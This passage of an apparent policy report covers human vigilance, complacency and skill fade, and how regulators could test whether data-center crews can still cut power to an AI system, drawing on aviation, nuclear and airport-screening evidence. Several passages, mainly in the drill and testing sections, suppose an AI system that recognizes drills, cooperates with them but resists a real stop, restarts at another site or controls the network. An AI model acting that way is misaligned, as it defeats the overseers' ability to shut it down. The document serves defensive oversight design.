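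If reluctance is the main cause, the watcher may be behaving sensibly. Rare signals are also easier to dismiss. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of events that were real signals from 2% to 36%, and people detected a smaller share of the signals when they were rarer. The same would probably happen with the AI misconduct alarm in the earlier example, which was nearly always false.

### When the machine has nearly always been right

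In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Forty people flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed at either a high or a low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for the others.

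After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people using automation whose reliability varied. They seem to have checked the consistent system less. But people who had nothing to do except monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied, so complacency in this experiment depended on having other work to do.

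In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automatic aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated trips containing 100 events that needed a response. The aid failed to announce six events, though accurate gauges and a map still showed them. People using the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while people who had never had it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and people followed an average of 3.92 of them.

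The aid still raised the overall share of correct responses from about 84% to 89%. A company looking only at average results would keep it, but a regulator worried about the rare event that the automation misses might reject it.

In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and undue deference to automated advice both arise largely from how people divide their attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and neither simple practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevent them.

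The crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, shows how quickly attention can lapse. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It killed a pedestrian about 19 minutes after the operator had begun the trip, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator had been looking at a phone throughout the trip and began to steer away only 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 39 miles an hour and was about 14 inches from the pedestrian. The NTSB listed the operator's failure to monitor first in its probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber had previously put two people in each test car.

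### Does a second person help?

Suppose each of two people misses 20% of the failures they are supposed to catch. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure only 4% of the time. But they may both trust the same display, or each may assume that the other is checking. If *p* is each person's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

*chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)*

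| Correlation between their misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (they always miss the same failures) | 20% |

A correlation of 0.5 between two people's misses removes half the benefit of adding the second person. People may also try less hard when they work with others. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as they did alone. If having a partner doubled each person's miss rate from 20% to 40%, two people would both miss 16% of failures even if their misses were independent.

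Skitka's second experiment compared 48 two-person crews with 48 students working alone, for a total of 144 students. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and having a second person made no significant difference. If one person misses 1.85 of six events, two people working independently should both miss only about 0.6 of them, so a second person should have been able to reduce misses substantially.

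But the experiment was a hard test for pairs, because the second person also had a sheet of multiplication problems and only the first could press the buttons. A partner with no other task might have helped more. Professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a parallel NASA experiment, but they all flew in pairs, so it couldn't show whether having a partner helped.

Training had a limited effect. Telling the students that people tend to trust automation too much reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice events the aid missed.

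On October 21, 2009, Northwest Airlines Flight 188 was cruising toward Minneapolis at 37,000 feet when a controller told the crew to change radio frequency. The first officer read the new frequency back correctly, but the crew never made contact on it, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. Both pilots had become absorbed in their laptops while the first officer explained the airline's new scheduling procedures, MPR News' *Pilots who overshot MSP airport were using laptops* (2009) reported. The airplane flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis.

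According to the NTSB, controllers had no contact with the flight for about an hour and 17 minutes, though it later landed safely with 144 passengers. People on the ground were also slow to react. Brief losses of radio contact were common, and the board found that controllers and their managers may have become complacent about them, according to AVweb's *NTSB Finds Communications Breakdown In Northwest Overflight*. A flight attendant finally broke the pilots' concentration by calling to ask when they would land. The attendant had a separate reason to care about the time and was not monitoring the flight.

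A second monitor at an AI site should have a separate source of information, such as a power meter that the company's software can't alter.

### Skills that fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what airline pilots can still do without automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different systems turned off. Although only two of them practiced at least sometimes with all the main flying aids off, the group's ability to read the instruments and control the airplane by hand was mostly intact.

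The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. None of the 16 regularly practiced navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed that part of the test without an error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. When the researchers showed the pilots false airspeed readings, all of them said something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 still slowed down until the stall warning went off.

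Pilots whose minds wandered more during the test made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study was small and had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost or why.

In a data center, the equivalent of hand control is opening a breaker, and an electrician will probably remember how to do that. Working out which breakers still feed a hall after half the displays have failed is more like navigation, and that skill would fade.

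The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centers introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

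The study is a reason to look for skill loss, but it is weak evidence that three months of AI use causes it. It was not a randomized trial, so something other than AI could have caused the fall in the detection rate. Fatigue is one possible explanation, because the doctors were busier in the later period. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, counting those done with AI. The patients or the working conditions may also have changed. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the earlier rate without it, and lost skill alone would not easily explain a lower rate when the AI was helping.

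A randomized experiment gives better evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. This is close to Bainbridge's worry that later generations may never acquire the skills that today's experts risk losing.

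### People who supervise AI

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that over-reliance can erode people's ability to control an AI system even when a human is formally in charge. Qazi and colleagues (2025) found evidence supporting this warning in an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. A well-tested system would make errors in far fewer than half of cases, so most real supervisors would have fewer chances to become suspicious than these doctors did.

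Records of actual use are more ambiguous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied people using Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. This difference could reflect complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something seems wrong. The figures don't measure how many problems users failed to notice.

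These supervisors can at least read the AI system's work, unlike a night crew at a data center.

### When people do notice, and when they rescue

Several things make monitoring easier. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect sounds more reliably than lights, and signals that combine the two more reliably than either alone. Longer signals are also easier to detect, up to about four seconds. People who first practice with frequent signals continue to do better after signals become rare. In one experiment, people practiced a detection task for several hundred trials, until it took little effort, and their performance then did not decline during the watch. Breaks and feedback on performance also help.

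Accident records exaggerate human failure because investigators seldom examine problems that people quietly correct. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a NASA report arguing that airline crews routinely adapt to equipment failures and changing conditions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers treat variation in what people do as a fault to remove, although training, procedures and automation would not work without people's ability to adapt.

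Pilots have sometimes saved badly damaged aircraft. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet over New York, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River with all 155 people aboard surviving. In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart soon after takeoff from Singapore and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The five pilots in the cockpit spent most of an hour working through the warnings before landing with nobody hurt.

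Those crews faced loud, obvious failures. Their responses are evidence that trained people can handle a situation well even when nobody has rehearsed it exactly. People notice faint signals less often, but it does happen. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund investigated why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, and discovered that someone had hidden a back door in a widely used program. He was measuring the system's performance at the time, so he was working with it closely instead of waiting for an alarm.

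### Rare events at an AI site

The experiments probably understate how badly people would watch for AI misconduct. Mackworth's participants saw 12 signals in 20 minutes. If a data center received one genuine stop order a year, an employee who worked 1,716 hours a year would be on shift for one about every five years. No experiment has tested signals nearly that rare, so the size of the decline in attention is a guess, but attention would almost certainly decline. This would most affect the developer's monitoring staff, who have to pick out rare misconduct from a stream of ordinary activity.

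A technician who only carries out orders needs much less vigilance, because the order can arrive as a siren and a flashing light that continue until somebody answers. Complacency could still affect the response, especially if every previous order had been a test or the automatic trip had always worked. A crew that assumed the trip had already cut the power might not go and check.

Loss of skill is therefore likely to be the bigger problem for facility staff. A technician may hear the siren at once and believe the order, but still spend ten minutes looking for the second power feed. Keeping those skills in use is another reason to give technicians some of the daily work of running the site. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored less well when they had other work, but that should matter little for a technician whose signal is loud enough to interrupt any job. Giving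 other work to someone who has to watch a screen for subtle signs of trouble would be a bad arrangement.

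## Testing whether staff can still stop the machine

A regulator can test whether a crew still knows its switchgear by sending a stop order and timing the response. Shutting off the servers costs money each time, so the regulator should do it only occasionally, to check that the crew can stop the site, and use cheaper tests often to check that people are present and alert.

### Records, alerters and questions

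Attendance records are the weakest test because staff can falsify them. A 2003 report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, describes a security officer who was the only protection for a vital area of a nuclear plant at the time. The officer falsified logs to show checks of the area's doors while in another part of the plant.

Alertness devices are a little better. Many locomotives have an alerter, which sounds an alarm if the engineer hasn't touched the controls for a while and brakes the train if nobody responds. In December 2013 a commuter train derailed in the Bronx, killing four people, after its engineer fell asleep. The cab had no alerter, only a pedal that brakes the train when released, which a sleeping person's foot can hold down. An alerter might have prevented the crash, though engineers can get used to resetting one without thinking. The random calls suggested earlier would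 check whether data center staff are alert, especially if the caller asked a different question each time.

Knowledge checks reveal more when staff have to work through a situation than when they just sign that they have read a procedure. Some airport screeners learned new procedures by signing a form to say they had read them, and told auditors that this did not ensure they understood what to do, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). When NRC officials gave nuclear guards scenarios that might call for deadly force, guards misunderstood or misapplied the guidance in 7 of 80 evaluations. An inspector could similarly ask a night technician to point out both power feeds to a hall. This would take a minute and wouldn't stop any servers, but it wouldn't show whether the technician would open the breakers.

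Simulator exercises, which reactor operators already repeat as part of their retraining, test actions as well as knowledge, but the results depend on how the exercises are scored. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most U.S. airport screening, began allowing up to two practice runs before the scored attempt at a practical skills test, and pass rates rose. Officials said the old format had made screeners anxious, which is plausible. But a data center regulator should score the first attempt, because a crew gets no practice run before a real stop order.

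### Planted test events

Baggage screeners almost never see a bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use software that adds stored images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners who spot an added image learn immediately that it was a test. The TSA retrains screeners whose monthly scores fall too low.

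Laboratory evidence suggests that planted targets improve detection. In an experiment reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Adding test trials that always contained a target raised detection of the rare targets in ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at shapes resembling the target that appeared most often in the test trials, but didn't examine more shapes.

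That explains why, in another of the experiments, students who saw only one of the two targets in the test trials got better at finding that target but not the other. The students were searching for letters, so the size of the effect could be quite different at an airport. But the result is a reason to rehearse more than one kind of stop, because a crew that practices cutting power every month may be no quicker at finding a forgotten network link.

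Screeners can also do badly despite years of being tested with planted X-ray images. In tests disclosed in 2015, undercover government teams got weapons or explosive materials past screeners 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. Screeners did better in a later round, but lawmakers still called the results poor. An undercover team can test the whole checkpoint, while planted images test only how well screeners read X-rays.

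At a data center, the equivalent of a false image is a stop order with a valid signature, sent through the real channel. The crew checks the order, walks to the switchgear and gets ready to open the breakers, but an inspector waiting there ends the test before any computing is lost. Crews may come to expect the inspector and slow down, so some orders have to end in a real shutdown.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

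Nuclear regulators test guards by staging attacks. Mock attackers try to reach and simulate destroying enough equipment to damage the reactor's fuel, while the plant's guards try to stop them. The NRC ran 80 of these evaluations from 1991 to 2001, and plants had up to a year's notice. GAO found that at least 45 plants had strengthened their defenses or training for the evaluation. Of those, 10 (22%) failed at least one exercise, compared with 19 of the other 35 (54%).

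Ordinary defenses were probably even weaker than the 54% suggests. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, plants used more guards than their security plans called for, 80% more on average. At least seven of the 35 plants that GAO counted as unprepared must therefore have had extra guards.

The attackers were also fairly weak. Many were off-duty guards or managers, and most carried rubber weapons, so referees sometimes couldn't tell who had been shot. The official who ran the program said it left out some capabilities that attackers were assumed to have, because too many plants would have failed and the program might have been abolished. An AI regulator could be tempted to make its tests easy for the same reason.

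Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 (47%) had failed. GAO counted 29 failures in all 80 evaluations, so either plants improved very quickly after 1998 or the two counts define failure differently.

Results are much better now. The NRC rates an exercise as ineffective when a plant fails to carry out its protective strategy properly. According to the NRC's report to Congress, 30 of 33 exercises in 2025 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The report shows only eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025. Lyman, a longtime critic of the agency, agrees that security has improved significantly since the 1990s. Repeated testing probably helped, though plants also hired more guards and built stronger barriers after September 2001.

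### Live shutdowns

Some technology companies already take data centers out of service on purpose. On November 18, 2021, the file-storage company Dropbox physically unplugged its San Jose data center from the rest of its network, as Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022) recount in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*. Users noticed nothing, but the test took more than a year to prepare.

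Google has deliberately caused failures in its own systems since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an annual companywide exercise that lasts several days. In one exercise, an imaginary earthquake took down a data center that housed internal systems. Some engineers had planned to switch to workstations at their offices but couldn't reach them because the login system had failed too, Network Computing reported. A data center crew running a similar exercise could discover that the badge readers on the switchgear room depend on the servers the crew has just turned off.

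These drills are good evidence that companies can cope with losing a site for a while. But a company passes its own drill if its services keep running. A regulator testing a stop order can use the same method, but pass the company only if the AI system stops and does not continue at another site.

By the earlier estimate, a full stop at the Wisconsin site costs about $890,000 an hour. If the site had eight equal halls, stopping one would cost about $111,000 an hour. Stopping one hall for an hour each quarter and the whole site for an hour each year would cost roughly $1.3 million and lose roughly 0.02% of the site's annual computing. The true cost could be several times higher, because a large site takes time to restart and some hardware may fail to restart at all.

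### What to measure

The most useful measure is the time from when the authority sends the stop order to when the utility's meter and the network records show that the hall is off. The regulator should look at the slowest times, not the average. If nine drills take 6 minutes each and the tenth takes 50, the average is 10.4 minutes, which would hide a serious failure to meet a 15-minute limit.

The share of drills completed should be calculated from all scheduled drills, including canceled ones. Three of the NRC's mock attack exercises were canceled in 2025, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. Those are good reasons, but a company might find reasons to cancel whenever it was short of staff. A cancellation that the company requests should count as a failure unless the regulator accepts the reason.

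An hour after the stop, an inspector should check that the breakers are still open and that the job hasn't restarted in another hall or at another site.

Hesitation over money is harder to measure. A regulator could randomly assign drills to idle halls and halls doing paid work, then compare how long crews take to open the first breaker. A hundred drills across the industry might show a pattern that a few at one site would not. Some drills could include the fake call from the chief executive suggested earlier for the licensing exam.

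### How many drills are enough

Drills are poor at proving that a crew is excellent. If a crew's true success rate were 95%, it would complete 59 drills in a row only about 4.8% of the time. A run of 59 successes therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 95%. For a success rate *p*, the number of drills needed with no failures is:

*n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)*

| Success rate to be shown | Successful drills in a row | Time needed at one a month |
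|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 1 year 2 months |
| 90% | 29 | 2 years 5 months |
| 95% | 59 | 4 years 11 months |
| 99% | 299 | nearly 25 years |

If one drill fails, showing a 95% success rate takes 93 drills in total instead of 59. The calculation assumes that drills are independent and resemble a real stop. At a single site, many of the staff will have left before the 59th drill, so the result would not describe the current crew.

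Drills are much better at exposing a crew that has become incapable, which is the realistic purpose of testing a single site. A crew that can complete only half its drills has about a 97% chance of failing at least one of the first five.

A regulator with 100 sites could finish 59 drills in a few months by running one at each of 59 randomly chosen sites, on randomly chosen shifts. If every drill succeeded, the regulator could be confident about the fleet as a whole, but 41 sites would remain untested, and one of them might have a crew that couldn't stop anything. Even a 95% success rate is not very reassuring when a model runs at several sites. If five sites each had a 95% chance of stopping on time, independently of the others, the chance that all five did so would be only about 77%.

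The same method makes the nuclear results look less impressive. If we treat the 33 exercises as a random sample, the 30 effective ones show with 95% confidence only that at least about 78% of such exercises would be effective.

### How tests fail

Advance warning of drills is the easiest problem to fix at a data center. Nuclear plants still got about six weeks' notice of mock attacks in 2012 because they needed a second guard force to protect the plant during them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*. NRC officials have argued that a surprise drill could get somebody shot, CBS News reported. Neither reason applies to a drill in which technicians open breakers, so the regulator could pick the time at random and send an inspector just beforehand to check that nobody is working inside the switchgear.

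The company can't save its work before a surprise test. If a job saves its progress every 30 minutes, an unannounced stop destroys 15 minutes of work on average, worth about $28,000 in one hall or $220,000 if the job spans the whole site. The Energy Department, which tests its own nuclear sites, also requires a site to make permanent any extra defenses it adds for an exercise. Similarly, a data center that brings in four more electricians for a drill should have to keep them.

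Even a surprise drill can become routine if the crew always opens the same breakers, so the regulator should vary the hall, the type of stop and the equipment that is out of order. If disabling the remote controls added half an hour to a hall stop, the extra time would cost about $56,000 in lost computing.

Inspectors based at a site can still miss what happens there, as they did at Peach Bottom, and covert tests are less reliable when staff know the testers. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and officials suspected that screeners had recognized some of the local testers. Rotating inspectors and having strangers repeat some of the drills would help. The cost would be mostly travel and wages, plus another $111,000 for each repeated hall stop.

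Companies that control the results have good reason to find no problems. GAO noted that none of 104 nuclear plants reported a security problem in its self-assessments in 2001, 2002 or the first half of 2003. Data can also go missing. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no false-image results in fiscal 2013, partly because new X-ray machines couldn't run the software.

The NRC is now giving plants more control over their mock attacks. Federal law requires these exercises at least every three years and tells the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest. In April 2026 the commissioners let companies help write the scenarios and decided that, after the current three-year cycle, the agency will only observe an exercise that the company runs (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). NRC staff had recommended the larger role in writing scenarios but warned that it could make oversight seem less independent.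 They also wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they said encouraged a "win or lose" mindset (King 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). Lyman argues that company-run exercises offer too many chances to tilt the result.

Lyman's worry seems justified, given what happened when an outsider repeated the airport tests. The staff are probably right that people learn more when mistakes don't count against them, so a data center company should be free to run practice drills. But official drills should be separate, and the regulator should start the clock, read the meter and publish the result. The company would then lose the full $111,000 an hour even on nights when it would have preferred to cancel the drill.

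An AI system that recognizes a drill could cooperate with it and resist a real stop. The regulator should keep the drill schedule off every network and use the same keys and channels for drills and real orders. It should also vary how long the drills last, because a system that expects to be running again in an hour has little reason to resist. An occasional day-long stop of one hall would cost about $2.7 million. In some drills, a team of people could play the AI system and try to keep a hall running, using the work-order software, the phones and the building controls.

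A drill can show whether the crew knows which breakers to open and whether the breakers work, but it can't show how an AI system would behave if it expected to be shut down permanently. Once a breaker is padlocked in the off position, the power it controls stays off whether or not the AI system cooperates.

### Signs that presence has become nominal

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Announced drills go much faster than surprise ones | The company prepares for tests, not for real orders |
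| The company often cancels or postpones drills | Some shifts are short of capable people |
| Self-assessments find no problems for years | Nobody is looking, or nobody dares to report |
| Night staff have not opened a breaker in the past year | Skills are fading |
| Staff phone a manager before acting | Their authority exists only on paper |
| Crews stop idle halls faster than busy ones | Money is causing hesitation |
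| Power returns, or the job restarts elsewhere, within the hour | The crew can interrupt the system but not stop it |

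## How staffing rules are relaxed

A company whose crew passes every drill can still ask its regulator to allow a smaller one, and regulators have often agreed. Companies usually argue that new equipment now does the work of the person they want to remove. Some long-distance airliners once flew with five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. A presidential inquiry had to settle whether airliners could also fly without the flight engineer.

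### The flight engineer

A flight engineer sat behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electrical system and cabin pressure. American rules required one on airliners heavier than 80,000 pounds if the FAA had certified the design before 1964. For later designs, the FAA dropped the weight rule and relied on the workload test described earlier. It then certified the Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots.

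The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, wanted to keep a third crew member, and some airlines agreed to fly their 737s with three. The dispute escalated when the FAA certified a larger DC-9 for two pilots while Boeing and Airbus were developing a new generation of jets. The union threatened a nationwide stoppage. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and the union agreed to accept its findings.

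That July, the task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. Two-pilot jets had been in service since the 1960s, and the task force found that their accident record was no worse than that of three-person jets. The new cockpits would also automate much of the flight engineer's work. Boeing had already built some 767s with an engineer's panel, and it converted nearly all of them for two pilots.

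The airliners designed since then have had far fewer fatal accidents per flight than the jets with three-person cockpit crews that they replaced, which shows that the union's worst fears were wrong. The lower accident rate doesn't prove that removing the flight engineer made flying safer, because engines, training and collision warnings improved over the same period.

Accidents support both sides. In 1972, all three crew members of an Eastern Air Lines jet were preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light, and nobody noticed that the airplane was descending into the Everglades. In 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa. The three-person crew needed an off-duty instructor to work the engine throttles while they tried to steer, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

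### Exemptions for reactors

The NRC's staffing table covers at most three reactors on a site. Until 2026, a company that wanted a crew outside the table had to ask for an exemption. Under 10 CFR 50.12, an exemption must be lawful, create no undue risk to the public and be consistent with national security. The company must also show special circumstances, for example that applying the rule is not necessary to achieve its underlying purpose.

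NUREG-1791, NRC guidance from 2005, explains how reviewers should judge a request for a smaller crew. They first examine how the company intends to run the plant, which conditions would strain the crew most, and what has happened at similar plants. The company must list the functions that keep the plant safe and assign each one to people or machines. It then breaks the functions assigned to people into tasks, groups the tasks into jobs, and works out how many people the jobs require. Finally, it must test the proposed crew, usually in a simulator. Because the company works out the crew size near the end of the process, it is harder for it to pick a cheap crew first and then justify it.

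NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, made the best-known case for a small crew. It wanted to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. Its first plan had six licensed operators per shift, and in 2021 the NRC approved a plan with three. The table requires ten operators for three running reactors with separate control rooms.

NuScale mainly argued that its reactors would shut down and cool themselves without operators, electricity or added water. Crews also worked through difficult scenarios in a simulator while observers measured their workload and checked whether they finished important tasks in time. The argument seems sound, but nobody had built the plant, which left a gap in the evidence. An earthquake could also disturb all 12 reactors at once, and three people could not attend closely to each of them, so the small crew is acceptable only if the automatic cooling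 works.

### Part 53

The NRC has since made such crews possible without an exemption. In March 2026 it announced Part 53, its first new set of rules for the initial licensing of reactors since 1989 (NRC, 2026). The rules are optional and took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) explains that a company using Part 53 can base its licensed staffing on its own analysis.

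Part 53 divides plants into two classes. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets the conditions for the class that needs fewer people. One condition is that the design must meet the NRC's safety criteria in an accident without relying on human action. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent" facility and must have individually licensed operators and senior operators, according to eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*.

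A self-reliant plant uses generally licensed reactor operators instead. The regulation licenses anyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not issue each person a license. The company trains and examines the operators under an NRC-approved program. They may work the controls and direct each other, and there is no separate senior grade.

Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a company with either class of plant writes its own staffing plan instead of following a national table, and the NRC approves the plan along with the operating license. For a plant that depends on operators, the company must support its proposed numbers with an analysis of what those people would have to do. A self-reliant plant must have enough operators to monitor its fueled reactors continuously, with someone responsible for the plant at all times.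 For both kinds, the company must also explain how it will cover maintenance, firefighting, security and emergencies, and how the crew can reach someone with engineering expertise when its training and procedures don't cover a problem.

Once the NRC approves the plan, the company must keep the crew it describes until the plant has permanently closed and removed its fuel, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*. A plan can therefore be as binding as the table, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they can no longer compare every plant's crew with the same published number.

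Part 53 could also allow remote operation. At a self-reliant plant, operators must be able to receive data from the reactor, send maintenance workers promptly and carry out their emergency duties immediately, all of which they could do from another town. At both kinds of plant, licensed operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location", which need not be beside the reactor. This may be enough for reactors, but a remote shutdown command at a data center would depend on a network that a hostile AI system might control.

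The requirement is still a useful precedent. The NRC has accepted that some reactors can handle accidents without human help, yet it requires a licensed person who can shut them down. It evidently considers that ability worth keeping even when its safety analysis does not depend on human action.

Part 53 also gives people a smaller role in adjusting a reactor's output. It allows load following, in which a reactor automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. K&L Gates says the older rules do not allow this. At least one of a licensed operator, an automatic control system or an automatic protection system must be able to immediately refuse an unsafe demand. A reactor built to supply a data center might therefore raise its output whenever the servers drew more power, without anyone approving each increase.

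### What the 2026 proposals would change

The NRC also proposed two large revisions of its older reactor rules in the summer of 2026, and only the second clearly deals with operator licensing. The first, unveiled on July 1, runs to more than 550 pages and could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). None of the 17 main provisions that Nuclear News describes would change operator licensing or crew size. The proposal itself, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not list Part 55, which governs operators' licenses, among the parts it would amend.

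One provision could affect crews indirectly by letting companies use numerical risk estimates to show that a plant change adds no more than minimal risk. A company could not remove a licensed operator this way, because the staffing table is a condition of its license. But it might automate some of the operator's tasks and later cite the lighter workload in a request for a smaller crew. The public comment period closed on August 31, and the final rule was due in December, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

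The second proposal, which would add the licensing flexibility mentioned earlier, followed on September 11. None of the changes gHale lists concerns the number of people on a shift. The proposal appears to be the revision of Part 55 that the NRC's slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), had planned for April. A later schedule in the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) gave June. The public had 30 days to comment after publication, and the existing licensing rules apply until the NRC issues a final version.

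The NRC has already simplified licensing without waiting for a new rule. According to its slides, it has folded a separate test of basic reactor knowledge into each plant's written exam, and it now ties the grading of mistakes on the operating test more closely to their importance to safety. Both changes seem reasonable. Along with the June proposal on drug testing and fatigue, they show that a regulator can relax the requirements for a crew without changing its size.

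### One pilot awake

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more reluctant to approve smaller crews. Long flights now carry three or four pilots, who take turns resting while two remain at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, these flights would carry only two. One would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing.

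Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault have worked on aircraft that could fly this way. Supporters say that little happens during most of a cruise, that automation can handle many emergencies until the second pilot returns, and that planned sleep would leave both pilots fresher for landing. Airlines would also save the wages of one or two pilots on each long flight.

Pilots' unions in Europe and America have campaigned against allowing a single pilot at the controls during the cruise. They argue that the second pilot catches mistakes as well as serving as a backup, and that regulators who accept the change will soon face pressure to allow one pilot for the whole flight. The unions also have an interest in protecting jobs, but their warnings about the risks could still be right.

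A study that EASA commissioned, published in 2025, concluded that flights where one pilot rests while the other flies alone could not be shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots in the cockpit, at least with current cockpit designs. The lone pilot might fall ill, fall asleep or make a mistake that nobody catches, and would have to leave the controls unattended to use the toilet. The resting pilot might wake up groggy and need several minutes to understand an emergency. EASA then turned to technology that could make flights with two pilots safer.

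A rough calculation shows why illness matters. Aviation doctors often treat a 1% annual chance of sudden incapacitation as the most they can accept in an airline pilot, partly because a second pilot can take over. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so that limit is about 1.1 in a million per hour. Suppose that airlines made 1,000 such flights a day, each with six hours of one pilot flying alone:

*365,000 flights × 6 hours × 0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 2.5 incapacitations a year*

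Most pilots are healthier than the limit allows, so the true figure would probably be lower. But each case would leave an airliner with nobody in control until the other pilot woke up. The aircraft would have to detect the problem, wake that pilot and fly safely in the meantime, and do all this almost every time.

A pilot left alone in the cockpit could also crash the plane deliberately. In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. EASA then recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would come in when a pilot left. In 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They said the practice had not improved safety and that opening the cockpit door more often created a security risk.

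### Who has to prove what

The table compares the main decisions.

| Proposed change | Who had to make the case | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jets without a flight engineer, 1981 | In practice, the union had to show that a third person was needed | Accident records of jets already in service | Allowed |
| Three operators for 12 NuScale reactors, 2021 | NuScale | Design analysis and simulator trials | Allowed |
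| A self-reliant plant under Part 53 | The company | Analysis showing that safety does not depend on human action | Possible with NRC approval |
| One pilot during the cruise, 2025 | Supporters of the change | Study of hazards, with no airline record | Not supported |

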